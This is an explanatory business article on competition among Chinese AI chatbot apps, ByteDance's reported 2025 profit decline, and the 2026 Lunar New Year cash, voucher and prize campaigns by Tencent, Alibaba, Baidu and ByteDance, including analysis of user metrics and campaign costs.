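# The contest for AI chatbot users in China and ByteDance's 2025 profit

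## The companies, their chatbots and how they are measured

An AI chatbot app is a consumer app built around a large language model, a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best-known Chinese chatbots are Doubao, Qwen, Yuanbao, Ernie and DeepSeek. All but DeepSeek belong to large internet companies that also run some of the country's busiest video, shopping, messaging and search services. In 2025 and early 2026 these companies competed for chatbot users with advertising, new features and cash gifts.

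On 20 April 2026 the news site Semafor tied this contest to the finances of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and of its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Semafor's *ByteDance profit falls on AI spending* (2026) is only a few sentences long, but it makes four separate claims:

1. ByteDance's profit fell by more than 70%.
2. Heavy spending on AI caused the fall.
3. Chinese technology companies have put user numbers ahead of making money.
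4. The large Lunar New Year giveaways illustrate that strategy.

Semafor based its report of the fall in profit on Chinese media, which relied on unnamed insiders. Caixin's *ByteDance's Profit Plunges 70% on Aggressive AI Spending* (2026) had appeared about eleven hours earlier. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance's Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment*, cited a single source, noted that ByteDance had not confirmed the figures, and calculated a 2025 profit of about $9 billion from the 2024 profit of $33 billion. The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending* reported that a ByteDance executive soon disputed what the 70% figure means. Other insiders gave far higher profits. Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025), written before the year had ended, cited about $50 billion, and a later account by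 董, *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*, cited $42 billion.

Lv's source said the AI spending went to computing power, infrastructure, and research and development, all in the second half of 2025, and Semafor's list is much the same. Neither list includes gifts or advertising for users. So even if AI spending caused the fall in profit, that does not show that the contest for users did.

The remark about user numbers concerns a whole industry and could be true even if ByteDance's profit had risen. Semafor offered the giveaways as an illustration and did not blame them for the fall in profit. They could not have caused it, because the companies began handing out digital red envelopes, a version of the traditional New Year cash gifts, in late January 2026, after the 2025 financial year had ended.

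### What the companies earn and what they disclose

ByteDance is not publicly listed and does not publish details of its global operations, according to 凤凰网's *TikTok欧洲和拉美营收91亿美元，首次盈利* (2026). Outsiders know even its revenue only from press reports. For 2025, 凤凰网 repeated a figure of $186 billion, while 虎嗅网's *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026) put it at about $200 billion. According to 虎嗅网, ByteDance's revenue in China comes from advertising, e-commerce and local services such as restaurant deals. Douyin is the company's largest single source of revenue, and roughly 30% of revenue comes from abroad, nearly all of it from TikTok. Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word*, observed that a private company faces less pressure from shareholders over profit. ByteDance can therefore fund an expensive app for some time without justifying it in public.

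Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed companies and publish accounts every quarter. (At the end of 2025 a dollar bought about 7 yuan.)

Alibaba's main business is online shopping. In the last three months of 2025 it had revenue of 284.8 billion yuan, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026), and more than half came from its Chinese e-commerce group. That group's largest source of revenue was the marketing fees and commissions merchants pay on its marketplaces, Taobao and Tmall. Cloud computing brought in another 43.3 billion yuan.

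Tencent owns the messaging and payment app WeChat, but games bring in more of its revenue than any other business. Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports total revenue of 751.8 billion yuan, including 241.6 billion from games. Advertising supplied 19% of the total, and payments, other financial services and cloud computing together supplied 31%.

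Baidu, the search company, is much smaller, with revenue of 129.1 billion yuan in 2025. Its revenue fell 3% from the year before (Baidu, 2026) because its older business, mostly search and feed advertising, shrank faster than its AI business grew. Of the three companies, Baidu is the least able to afford a long period of giveaways.

The published accounts do not show how much the companies spent on winning chatbot users. Alibaba reports its Qwen business in a segment called "All others", alongside supermarkets, logistics and maps. Tencent attributes higher marketing expenses to its AI apps and its games, but does not give a separate figure for each.

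*Operating profit* is the profit from running the business. *Net profit* is what remains after all other items, including interest, tax and changes in the value of financial assets and liabilities. A company can make an operating loss and still report a net profit. In 2025 Baidu made an operating loss of 5.8 billion yuan, after writing down the value of its assets by 16.2 billion, but reported a net profit of 5.6 billion because interest and investments brought in more than the business lost. The 70% figure for ByteDance refers to net profit, which is more exposed than operating profit to items unrelated to selling advertisements or running a chatbot.

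*Capital expenditure* is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers. A company that buys servers for 10 billion yuan and expects to use them for five years deducts about 2 billion a year from profit as depreciation. It deducts wages, advertising and rented computing power in full straight away. Tencent's capital expenditure, for example, more than tripled in 2024, to $10.7 billion, according to RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates*. Its profit still rose by 17% in 2025, although it also reported higher depreciation from AI that year. Because capital expenditure lowers profit gradually, there is reason to be cautious about blaming it for a collapse in profit within a single year.

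### The apps and where their users come from

ByteDance released Doubao in August 2023, ahead of most rivals. ByteDance steers people to the app from Douyin and from Toutiao, its news service (TechNode, 2025). Tencent followed with Yuanbao in May 2024. Tencent also owns WeChat, which together with its mainland version, Weixin, had 1.418 billion monthly users at the end of 2025. By March 2025, Tencent was testing Yuanbao inside WeChat, where it could summarize articles and respond to pictures and files (TechNode, 2025).

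Ernie Assistant is part of Baidu's main search app. That app had 679 million monthly users in December 2025, a number that had not grown in a year, and about 30% of them used the assistant.

The Qwen app shares its name with Alibaba's family of language models. Alibaba wants the app to draw on its shopping, payment, map and travel services, and Alibaba (2025) described it as an "AI-powered gateway to daily life". In this contest, a gateway is the app that people open first and use to reach everything else. But Alibaba did not connect Taobao, the payment service Alipay and the others in depth until 15 January 2026, so the gateway was still largely a plan at the end of 2025.

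Unlike the other companies, DeepSeek has no video, shopping or messaging app to direct users to its chatbot. It is a research company in Hangzhou, and its users came because its models had become famous.

### Counting users

*Daily active users* are the different people or devices that open an app at least once in a day, and *monthly active users* are those that open it at least once in a month. Someone who opens Doubao only once in September counts as one monthly user, the same as someone who opens it every morning. But the first person is included in the daily figure on only one day, while the second is included on all thirty. A campaign that offers people a gift for opening an app can therefore greatly increase the monthly figure but have little effect on the daily one a few weeks later.

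*Retention* is the share of new users who still use an app after a stated time. If 100 people install an app on 1 February and 40 of them are using it on 3 March, its 30-day retention is 40%.

User numbers also depend on what counts as an AI app. QuestMobile, the research firm behind most of the published figures, measures stand-alone AI apps separately from AI features inside other software, as TechNode (2026) explained. For September 2025, QuestMobile found 287 million people using stand-alone AI apps and 706 million using AI features within other apps, with many people in both groups, according to Parameter. Baidu's figure of 202 million monthly users for Ernie Assistant belongs in the second category. Comparing it with QuestMobile's count for Doubao would make Baidu the market leader, which hardly anyone believes.

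### How the contest stood at the end of 2025

DeepSeek started the contest. Early in 2025 its models drew attention around the world, and so many people tried its chatbot that they often saw a message that the server was busy. Tencent took advantage of this in February by adding DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, to Yuanbao, so people could use it on Tencent's servers. Tencent also began testing DeepSeek in WeChat, as Fortune (2025) reported.

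Tencent then advertised heavily. Lu's *Riding the DeepSeek wave* describes a campaign across WeChat, the video site Bilibili and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, as well as ads shown to people who searched Baidu for "deepseek". On 22 February Yuanbao passed Doubao in Apple's Chinese download chart, and in early March it passed DeepSeek as well. Tencent's managers said Yuanbao's daily users rose more than 20-fold over February and March. A summary attached to Caixin's *China's AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026) put the rise after the DeepSeek link at tenfold. Yuanbao had been a minor app, so both multiples are hard to interpret without a starting number.

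Spending of this sort, on gifts, vouchers, advertising and sponsorship meant to bring in new users, is called *user acquisition*. KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead* reports that the tracking firm AppGrowing estimated advertising for Yuanbao at nearly 6 billion yuan by July 2025. That looks high, because Tencent's selling and marketing expenses for all its products rose by only 5.3 billion yuan in the whole of 2025. Either Tencent cut its marketing elsewhere, or AppGrowing used market prices for advertising that cost Tencent less, such as space in its own apps.

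Despite the campaign, Yuanbao had less than a fifth of Doubao's monthly users by September. DeepSeek's monthly users fell by 4% between July and August, and almost 40% of the people who left it in May went to Doubao, according to QuestMobile figures cited by Chow in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*. Chow linked Doubao's lead to steady improvements to the product, such as the real-time video calls ByteDance added in May.

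Alibaba came late, relaunching Qwen on 17 November 2025 and announcing 10 million downloads within a week. It had renamed and merged chatbot apps that it already offered, according to a Bloomberg report in China Daily, *Alibaba's main AI app debuts strongly in effort to rival ChatGPT* (2025). Some of Qwen's early users may therefore have carried over from the old apps.

| App | Monthly active users | Date | Source |
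|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 172 million | September 2025 | QuestMobile, in Parameter |
| DeepSeek | 145 million | September 2025 | QuestMobile, in Parameter |
| Yuanbao | about 33 million | September 2025 | QuestMobile, in Parameter |
| Qwen | more than 30 million | within 23 days of the November relaunch | KrASIA |
| Ernie Assistant | 202 million (inside the Baidu app) | December 2025 | Baidu |

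In December QuestMobile counted 155 million weekly users for Doubao, nearly twice as many as for DeepSeek. Yuanbao came third and Qwen fifth, behind an app from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, according to KrASIA's *Doubao tops China's AI app rankings* (2025). (By May 2026 Doubao's monthly count had reached 382 million.)

In late December, people inside ByteDance also said that Doubao had passed 100 million daily users. That figure is less certain, because Reuters, in *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU*, reported a survey in which Doubao peaked at 100 million during the New Year holiday, two months later and after a national television campaign. The insiders may have counted uses that the survey missed, but Doubao ranks first whichever figure is right.

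The same insiders said that ByteDance had spent less on marketing Doubao than on any other of its products that reached 100 million daily users, and that retention had stayed strong through 2025, though they gave no percentage. If they were right, ByteDance had until then gained fewer of its users through paid marketing than Tencent had. But each link to Doubao on Douyin takes up space that ByteDance could have sold to an advertiser, and that lost revenue does not appear in a marketing budget.

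Companies keep spending on chatbot users after attracting them. *Inference cost* is the computing cost of answering users' requests, as distinct from the cost of training the model. When someone asks Doubao to turn a photograph into a cartoon, ByteDance pays for the chips and electricity even if that person never pays ByteDance. Companies measure this work in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. By December 2025, Doubao's models, which ByteDance also sells to businesses, were handling more than 50 trillion tokens a day. Every further question adds to the cost of running a chatbot, whereas an ordinary social app costs little more to run when a user spends another ten minutes on it. According to KrASIA, some people within ByteDance warned that having so many users could reduce the company's margins while it was still unclear how to earn money from them.

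## The Lunar New Year 2026 giveaways

In January and February 2026, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance gave cash, vouchers and prizes to people who used their chatbots around the Lunar New Year. The public holiday began on 15 February and lasted nine days, with New Year's Eve on the 16th. Tencent had introduced digital red envelopes in WeChat in January 2014. A year later, the hosts of the state broadcaster's New Year gala told viewers to shake their phones to win them, which sped up the spread of mobile payments across China, as Cheng recalled in *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza*. Ma Huateng, Tencent's chief executive, hoped to repeat that success with Yuanbao, according to Huang (2026) in *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"*.

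### Baidu and Tencent begin with cash

Baidu and Tencent both announced their campaigns on 25 January. Baidu's 500 million yuan campaign ran from 26 January to 12 March, according to Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), a summary of research by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. A single red envelope could hold up to 10,000 yuan, and Baidu also gave away iPhones and televisions. People took part by collecting cards and guessing passwords. Diandian's *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026) described some tasks that required people to use the chatbot itself, for example to identify an object in a photograph or generate a video. These tasks made people try functions that they might never have looked for.

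Tencent began giving out 1 billion yuan through Yuanbao on 1 February. The offer worked as follows:

1. A person installed Yuanbao or updated it to the latest version, which EyeShenzhen (2026) reported as a condition of receiving anything.
2. The app gave each user daily chances to draw a red envelope. Most red envelopes in these campaigns held only a few cents, but Yuanbao's top prize was 10,000 yuan, according to AFP's *Chinese tech giants splash billions on red‑envelope giveaways to boost AI adoption*.
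3. Users earned more draws by completing tasks, such as making a picture with the chatbot.
4. They could also send a link to friends. Each friend who claimed a red envelope through the link earned the sender one more draw, up to a limit of 30, as 刺猬公社 explained in *微信封禁自家“兄弟”红包，打的什么牌？* (2026).
5. From 4 February, users could withdraw their winnings.

People needed the app to collect, so a friend who accepted a link might install it and then had the same reason to send links. Tencent was paying its users for promotion that it would otherwise have bought as advertising. If every 100 participants bring in 120 friends, those 120 bring in 144, and the campaign keeps growing until it runs short of new people. If every 100 bring in only 80, each round is smaller and the growth soon stops.

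Tencent paid users very little for forwarding links. It later reported 3.6 billion draws. Even if those draws gave away the whole 1 billion yuan, the average prize was about 0.28 yuan, or 4 US cents, and someone who earned all 30 extra draws could expect about 8 yuan. The slim chance of a large prize was probably a stronger reason to keep forwarding links than the usual winnings.

Tencent rewarded the habits of opening Yuanbao every day and sending links to friends. Only some of the tasks involved the chatbot, and people could claim the basic red envelope without asking it anything. To give them something else to do in the app, Tencent also distributed red envelopes through Yuanbao Pai, a social feature it had begun testing on 26 January. It planned to let friends watch videos or listen to music together there.

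Yuanbao reached first place among free apps in Apple's Chinese store on 1 February and stayed there for five days. Doubao, which had led the chart for months, was fifth by 4 February. Yuanbao's servers faltered on 2 February, which Tencent blamed on a surge in traffic.

### WeChat blocks Yuanbao's links

People shared most of the links through WeChat. The links filled family groups and groups for neighbors in the same building, and some irritated members left or were removed, according to Huang. WeChat's rules on outside links forbid "induced sharing", meaning offers that reward people for passing a link on.

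Tencent's managers had anticipated the problem. An internal letter, which the news site The Paper reported on 2 February, argued that Yuanbao's campaign was fundamentally different from the marketing that WeChat prohibited, because anyone could claim a basic red envelope without completing a task. That was true of the first draw, but each of the next 30 depended on another person accepting a link.

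On the morning of 4 February, the WeChat team stopped Yuanbao's links from opening inside WeChat. It said that users had complained of harassment and that the campaign led people to share links in groups too often. Yuanbao and WeChat belong to separate business groups within Tencent. According to 刺猬公社, the Yuanbao team replied within minutes that it was changing how sharing worked.

The campaign continued after the block. People could still copy the link and open it in a browser, and Tencent later replaced the links with "password red envelopes", which people shared as a text code. But some people who would have claimed with one tap give up at each extra step. In the example above, a fall from 120 to 80 new participants per 100 would stop the growth. Yuanbao was still first in Apple's chart the day after the block, and lost the lead only when Alibaba began giving away tea.

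### Alibaba gives away tea

Alibaba had announced its 3 billion yuan plan on 2 February. It was the company's largest investment in a Spring Festival campaign, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen app launches $420 million Spring Festival campaign* (2026), and the first part ran from 6 to 12 February.

Anyone who updated Qwen or invited a new user received a 25-yuan voucher, which had no minimum spend and was enough for a milk tea. More than 300,000 drinks shops accepted it, including Heytea and Luckin branches, according to Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). To use it, a person told Qwen they wanted a milk tea, chose one from a list of drinks at nearby shops, said how they liked it, and paid through Alipay without leaving the app. Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026) explained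 that Alibaba wanted people to get used to having a chatbot buy things for them.

Tencent's Yuanbao users could win cash and spend it anywhere, whereas Alibaba's Qwen users got nothing of value until they completed an order through the chatbot. KrASIA's *Alibaba’s latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce* described the Qwen campaign as a more targeted commercial experiment than a standard chatbot giveaway. Qwen's reward was also guaranteed, and worth about 90 times the average Yuanbao draw. Each order ran through services Alibaba already owned, mainly Taobao Flash Sale, its *quick-commerce* business, which delivers meals and goods within about an hour. Users could later put vouchers toward groceries, cinema tickets, flights and hotels as well.

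Alibaba was not ready for the response. Qwen took 5 million orders in the first five hours and 10 million in the first nine, and people in several parts of China could not open the event page. Alibaba told the business news service Yicai that it was "urgently adding resources" (*Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages*).

The rush also swamped shops and couriers. Global Times (2026) reported that photographs and videos of drinks chains overwhelmed by orders spread across Chinese social media over the weekend. Ten million orders across 300,000 shops would average only about 33 per shop over nine hours, so the pressure probably fell on popular chains at busy times. Alibaba could add servers within hours, faster than a tea shop could hire and train staff.

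Also on 6 February, the WeChat team blocked the link for sharing Qwen's vouchers and stopped people from copying the invitation text, according to TRT World's *AI driving New Year consumer demand in China* (2026). The team again cited the rule against induced sharing. Alibaba is one of Tencent's main competitors, so the block helped Tencent whatever the reason for it. But the team had applied the same rule to Tencent's own app, Yuanbao, two days earlier, and would have struggled to defend blocking Qwen if it hadn't.

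Losing the links seems to have hurt Qwen less than it might have hurt Yuanbao. Users could claim a voucher just by updating the app, and news of the free tea spread without WeChat. Qwen replaced Yuanbao at the top of Apple's chart on 6 February and stayed there until the 13th. Alibaba announced on 7 February that it would extend the campaign to the end of the month, and later kept the vouchers valid until 3 March.

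### ByteDance goes on television

ByteDance announced its campaign last, on 10 February, and built it around the gala that the state broadcaster, CCTV, shows on New Year's Eve. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, was the program's exclusive AI cloud partner. Doubao offered more than 100,000 prizes, including robots and cars, as reported in Caixin's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026). There was cash too. From 13 to 16 February, users could draw red envelopes worth up to 8,888 yuan. (The market regulator summoned seven large platform companies to talks about fair competition in the middle of that draw, on 14 February.)

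On the night of the gala, the hosts repeatedly told viewers to open Doubao and use it to write a New Year greeting or turn themselves into a cartoon-like avatar. The broadcast also showcased ByteDance's models. In one segment, flower spirits and historical figures moved through painted scenes, and the hosts revealed only afterwards that ByteDance's AI had generated the images. The company had released Seedance 2.0, the video model used for much of this work, on 12 February and a new version of Doubao's main model two days later. Some of the prizes also advertised Doubao, whose model supplied the assistants in the cars and the voices of the robots, which came from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree.

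ByteDance reached people through television, whereas Tencent had relied on users to forward its offer to friends. This meant ByteDance did not need its competitor's messaging app. Making a greeting with Doubao was also closer to ordinary chatbot use than entering a cash draw, because it taught people how to ask for text or a picture. But people have a use for New Year greetings only once a year, unlike tea, which they buy all year round.

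AI-generated pictures were expensive to offer to a national audience. According to Cheng, a Volcano Engine executive's estimates imply that generating a picture takes at least 100,000 times as much computing as a red envelope. ByteDance said its models processed 63.3 billion tokens a minute at the busiest moment. That was about 1.8 times the December average of about 35 billion a minute, so the gala sharply increased a load that was already heavy.

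### The results the companies announced

The companies published large numbers during the holiday. The numbers are their own, and they do not all measure the same thing.

**Qwen.** Alibaba counted more than 120 million orders in the first six days, according to its own article, *Qwen App’s CNY campaign attracts over 120 million orders* (Wang, 2026). The total reached about 200 million by 23 February. Orders therefore averaged about 20 million a day up to 11 February and fewer than 7 million a day afterwards, when the first part of the offer was ending. People ordered 102 million cups of tea, fruit tea and coffee over the whole period, so drinks made up a large part of the business.

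Alibaba also said that more than 130 million people had made their first AI-assisted purchase through Qwen by 17 February. Even using the later total of 200 million orders, that is an average of about one and a half orders per person. Most of these buyers had therefore ordered through a chatbot only once or twice, which is enough to learn how it works but not to form a habit.

Some of the other figures are hard to interpret. Cinema bookings through Qwen rose 372-fold on 15 and 16 February, according to the summary attached to Caixin's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). But Alibaba had connected its ticketing service, Damai, to Qwen only on 6 February, so bookings may have started from almost nothing. The summary also reports that people used the command "Qwen help me" 5 billion times by 17 February. That is at least 25 times for every order, so the count must include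 many uses besides completed purchases.

Tencent reported 3.6 billion draws in Yuanbao's giveaway and 1 billion pictures and other items made with AI. Each person could draw many times, so the number of draws is a poor measure of how many people took part. Tencent put Yuanbao's monthly users at 114 million, which would mean an average of about 32 draws each. The AI-made items are better evidence that people tried the chatbot, although users could earn extra draws by making them.

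ByteDance reported that Doubao had more than 1.9 billion interactions during the almost five-hour gala, along with more than 50 million images and 100 million greetings, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Li, 2026). The images and greetings together equal about 8% of the interactions. It is unclear what people were doing in the other 92%, though some may have sent several messages to get one picture right. QuestMobile counted 144.5 million Doubao users that day, so the average user would have had about 13 interactions.

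**Ernie.** Baidu said on 10 February that Ernie Assistant's monthly users had quadrupled since its campaign began, while image generation had risen 50-fold and video generation 40-fold. The user count cannot have quadrupled from the 202 million that Baidu reported for December, because that would make 808 million, more than the 679 million people who used the entire Baidu app. Baidu must have started from a much smaller figure, perhaps for a different version of the assistant. The increases in image and video generation are easier to believe, but Baidu was rewarding people for making images and videos.

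The companies also wanted to reach people who had been slow to take up AI, especially older people and those outside the big cities. Alibaba said nearly half of Qwen's orders came from counties and rural areas. Tencent said 49% of participants in Yuanbao's red envelope campaign lived in third-tier cities or smaller places, which include most Chinese cities outside the largest and richest. These shares suggest that the offers reached people well beyond Beijing and Shanghai, but without the shares from before the campaign, they don't show whether the gifts changed who used the apps.

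The evidence on age is weaker. Wang reported that about 1.56 million people aged 60 and above had made their first online purchases through Qwen in the first six days. Huanqiu's *春节集中“上新” AI产品成热门“电子年货”* later reported that 130 million people had ordered with AI for the first time, of whom nearly 4 million, or only about 3%, were over 60. More than 40% of users were born in the 2000s, according to the same report, and free milk tea would probably appeal to them.

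### What the campaigns cost

Baidu promised to give away 500 million yuan, Tencent 1 billion and Alibaba 3 billion, for a total of 4.5 billion yuan, or about $640 million. This total excludes advertising for the campaigns. It also excludes ByteDance's giveaway, because the company announced the number of prizes and the most cash a person could win, but not an overall budget.

Two outside estimates are much higher. Morgan Stanley put the total for the four companies at more than 8 billion yuan. DataEye, a Chinese data firm, estimated that marketing for Qwen, Doubao and Yuanbao alone cost more than 10 billion yuan before and after the holiday.

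| Company | Announced offer | Morgan Stanley, in Wallstreetcn | DataEye, in Diandian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 3 billion yuan | more than 5 billion | 6 billion |
| ByteDance | no total | far more than 1.5 billion | 1.5–2 billion |
| Tencent | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Baidu | 500 million yuan | 500 million | not included |
| Total | 4.5 billion yuan | more than 8 billion | more than 10 billion |

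DataEye's three company figures add up to 8.5 billion to 9 billion yuan, at least 1 billion less than its total. Adding Baidu's 500 million would not make up the difference. The rest could be advertising that DataEye did not assign to a particular company. DataEye's figure for Yuanbao equals the amount Tencent promised in red envelopes, so it includes no advertising, although Tencent must have spent something on promoting the offer. Diandian does not explain the difference, so the 10 billion is best treated as a rough figure.

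Alibaba accounts for most of the gap between the announced offers and the estimates. Morgan Stanley multiplied about 200 million orders by 25 yuan to get 5 billion yuan, then added an allowance for other marketing. By that method, Alibaba would have used up its original 3 billion in the first six days, which fits Diandian's account that the company added money later. But the method assumes that every order used a voucher and that every voucher cost Alibaba the full 25 yuan. If someone bought a 15-yuan tea and lost the rest of the voucher, the subsidy was only 15 yuan, and 200 million orders at that price would cost 3 billion. On 25 February, Pan and Goh of Reuters still reported that Alibaba had spent 3 billion. The true cost could be anywhere from 3 billion to 5 billion yuan, or higher if advertising is included.

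Morgan Stanley valued ByteDance's prizes at about 1.5 billion yuan, an average of 15,000 yuan for each of 100,000 prizes. That seems high for a list that included smart speakers as well as robots and cars, and manufacturers may have supplied some of the goods cheaply in return for an appearance on the country's most-watched program. But the estimate excludes the cash red envelopes and whatever ByteDance paid for its place in the gala.

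Morgan Stanley's categories were cash, order subsidies, media exposure and traffic that the companies directed from their other apps. They did not include computing, so the cost of answering 1.9 billion requests in one evening would be extra. But DataEye's upper figure for Doubao's campaign, 2 billion yuan, is less than $300 million, which is small compared with even the lowest estimate of ByteDance's 2025 profit.

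## The arguments for and against paying for users

Chatbot companies in China paid users billions of yuan to use products that were already free. Supporters of the spending argue that the companies were buying a market position that could earn them money for years. Critics answer that people who come for a gift can leave when it runs out, and that a rival will offer them another.

### The case for paying

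Someone who wants a milk tea usually opens a shopping or delivery app and scrolls through a list of shops, some of which have paid to appear near the top. A chatbot replaces that list with a few suggestions and can place the order. Its owner can then decide which shops appear and which payment service handles the money, and can charge for both. Kyle Chan, who follows Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Michigan Public that Alibaba sees the AI model as the starting point for everything else people do online. The Asia Society pointed out that the chatbot's owner would also collect data on how people use it, which could help improve the next model.

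A chatbot could also take business from established companies. Dao Insights' *Big tech, Red packets and the race for AI user loyalty* called Tencent's campaign defensive, because people who get used to asking Doubao or Qwen for help may spend less time in Tencent's apps. Ma Huateng told Tencent's staff on 26 January that among its businesses "the only one currently worth significant investment and spending is AI", as Sun (2026) reported. He also admitted the company had been slow. The 1 billion yuan Tencent gave away was about 0.7% of its yearly advertising revenue, so the campaign was worth its cost if it prevented even a small permanent loss of advertising.

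Supporters also argue that companies should pay for users early, because the first chatbot people learn to use might become a habit. The number of people using generative AI in China more than doubled in the first half of 2025, to 515 million, according to official figures cited by Inside Retail. That was only 36.5% of the population, so most people had yet to settle on a chatbot. Jacob Cooke, who runs the consultancy WPIC, thought a "land grab" for users still made sense early in a product's life, although he expected the most useful apps to keep them.

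The holiday helps the companies reach older people, because families are together and younger relatives can show them how an app works. A shared red envelope also comes with a personal introduction, which an ordinary advertisement lacks. More than 34 million people received a Yuanbao red envelope shared by someone else, according to Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Data on 1 Billion Yuan Cash Red Packet Campaign*.

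George Chen, an analyst at the Asia Group, told Michigan Public that "history is repeating". In his view, the contest between Alibaba and Tencent over payment apps a decade earlier helped Chinese e-commerce grow quickly. That is a good reason for the public to welcome another contest, but shareholders also need the company that spends the money to earn it back.

### What WeChat's red envelopes achieved

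Ma Huateng hoped to repeat Tencent's earlier success with payments. At the start of 2015, Alipay handled about four-fifths of mobile payments in China and Tencent about a tenth. *Gift Contagion in Online Groups* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) puts Tencent's share at roughly 40% by the end of 2016. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, compared Tencent's red envelopes to the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to IMD's *The red envelope war in 2018*.

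Users had already linked more than 200 million bank accounts to WeChat before the 2015 holiday, according to South China Morning Post's *Alibaba, Tencent spark battle for virtual red envelopes during ‘China’s Super Bowl’*, though people often credit this rise to that year's gala alone. The investment firm a16z, for example, wrote that Tencent paid $8 million to sponsor the gala and obtained the payment details of more than 200 million users. The fee was a small part of the cost, since Tencent had also promised more than 500 million yuan in cash and 3 billion yuan in shopping coupons.

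WeChat's users did much to spread its payment service by sending each other red envelopes. They had to link a bank account to send one, and most of the money they sent was their own. Recipients could send another envelope or spend the money in WeChat on cinema tickets, train tickets or taxis, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat red envelopes help drive online payments use in China*. The custom therefore continued after Tencent's gifts ended. On New Year's Eve in 2017, people exchanged 14.2 billion red envelopes on WeChat.

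Yuan and colleagues measured how much receiving a gift led people to give. WeChat splits a group red envelope into random shares, so the researchers could compare people who opened their shares at the same point in the order, from envelopes with the same total value and number of shares. For each extra dollar they received, people sent about 18 cents back to the group within a day, mainly because more of them decided to send something. If the same rate held in every later round, one dollar would lead to only about 22 cents of further gifts, so most of the giving must have come from the New Year custom. The researchers chose groups that already exchanged many red envelopes, and the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

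A WeChat Pay user who left would have lost an easy way to exchange money with friends, who had linked their own bank cards to the same service. Tencent also kept Alipay out of WeChat, so Alibaba could not offer a competing service there. Even so, Alipay still had 54.5% of mobile payments in 2019, against 39.5% for Tencent.

Baidu's attempt that year was less successful. It sponsored the gala and gave away 1 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *China’s Internet Giants Hand Out Billions of Yuan in Digital Red Envelopes* (2019), or 1.9 billion, according to Liao's *Baidu Posts First Quarterly Loss Since Listing* (2019). Around 300 million people used its app during the broadcast. To withdraw their winnings, they had to link a bank card to Baidu's financial arm, much as WeChat's users had linked theirs.

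Caixin's *Baidu Posts Net Loss of 47 Million for First Quarter* (2019) reports that Baidu had 174 million daily users by the end of March, 28% more than a year earlier. That is about 38 million more users. Even if the campaign brought in all of them, each cost at least 26 yuan, or 50 yuan using Liao's figure. Baidu's finance chief called the campaign successful but said it had reduced margins, and the company made its first quarterly loss since listing in 2005.

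People linked cards to collect prizes from Baidu, but this did not make Baidu a major payment company. These users had no circle of friends there to send money to. Alipay and WeChat Pay together had 94% of the market in 2019.

### What could keep people using one chatbot

Qwen has some of the advantages of a linked bank card, because it already has Alipay users' delivery addresses and can take payment with one tap. But these users can also pay with Alipay in many other apps, so they lose very little by leaving Qwen. Alibaba could give them more reason to stay by blocking other chatbots from ordering from its shops, as Tencent once shut Alipay out of WeChat.

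Memory may matter more in the long run. A chatbot that stores facts about someone's job, family and earlier questions can give useful answers with less explanation from the user, and anyone who switches has to supply those facts again. This advantage takes months of regular use to build, so someone who has only ordered one free tea loses almost nothing by switching. Even a regular user could copy a summary of those facts into another chatbot in a few minutes.

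Tencent has also tried to make its chatbot, Yuanbao, social. *Tencent unveils AI-powered social feature amid intense competition* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Yuanbao Pai lets people form groups that include the chatbot as a member. Ma Huateng wanted to build on the relationships people already had through Tencent's apps. But those friends already talk to one another on WeChat and need a reason to hold the same conversation in Yuanbao. Even if they find one, most of what people ask a chatbot involves nobody else, so they can switch to Doubao without persuading their friends to follow.

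### The case against paying

Sun (2026), in *Even a 1 Billion Yuan in Red‑packet Giveaway Can’t Buy an AI*, made the critics' argument two days into Yuanbao's campaign. Sun wrote that WeChat Pay kept its users because they had linked their cards and their friends used it, whereas people choose a chatbot for the quality of its answers. Someone might collect 200 yuan from Yuanbao and then open a better chatbot to write a difficult program. If Yuanbao's answers were worse, attracting more users would only mean that more people noticed. Sun compared Yuanbao to Internet Explorer, which came with every Windows computer and still lost to Google's faster browser, Chrome.

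DeepSeek became popular without offering gifts, which supports part of this argument, although many of its users later moved to Doubao. Sun's example of a difficult program describes only some of what people want from a chatbot, since ordering tea or writing a New Year greeting does not require the best model.

People can also keep several chatbots on one phone instead of switching. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver, told Michigan Public that he had used Qwen once to get a free milk tea and then gone back to Doubao. One driver proves little about 130 million buyers, but going back was free for him and would have been for the others too. Apple's download chart also showed how easily people added another app. On 17 February the top four apps were the health chatbot Ant Afu, Yuanbao, Doubao and Qwen, all of which had run holiday promotions, according to a summary attached to a Caixin article.

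Computing costs make the problem worse, because a user who stays for years without buying anything costs a chatbot's owner more than one who leaves after the holiday. The companies therefore need to earn money from users as well as keep them.

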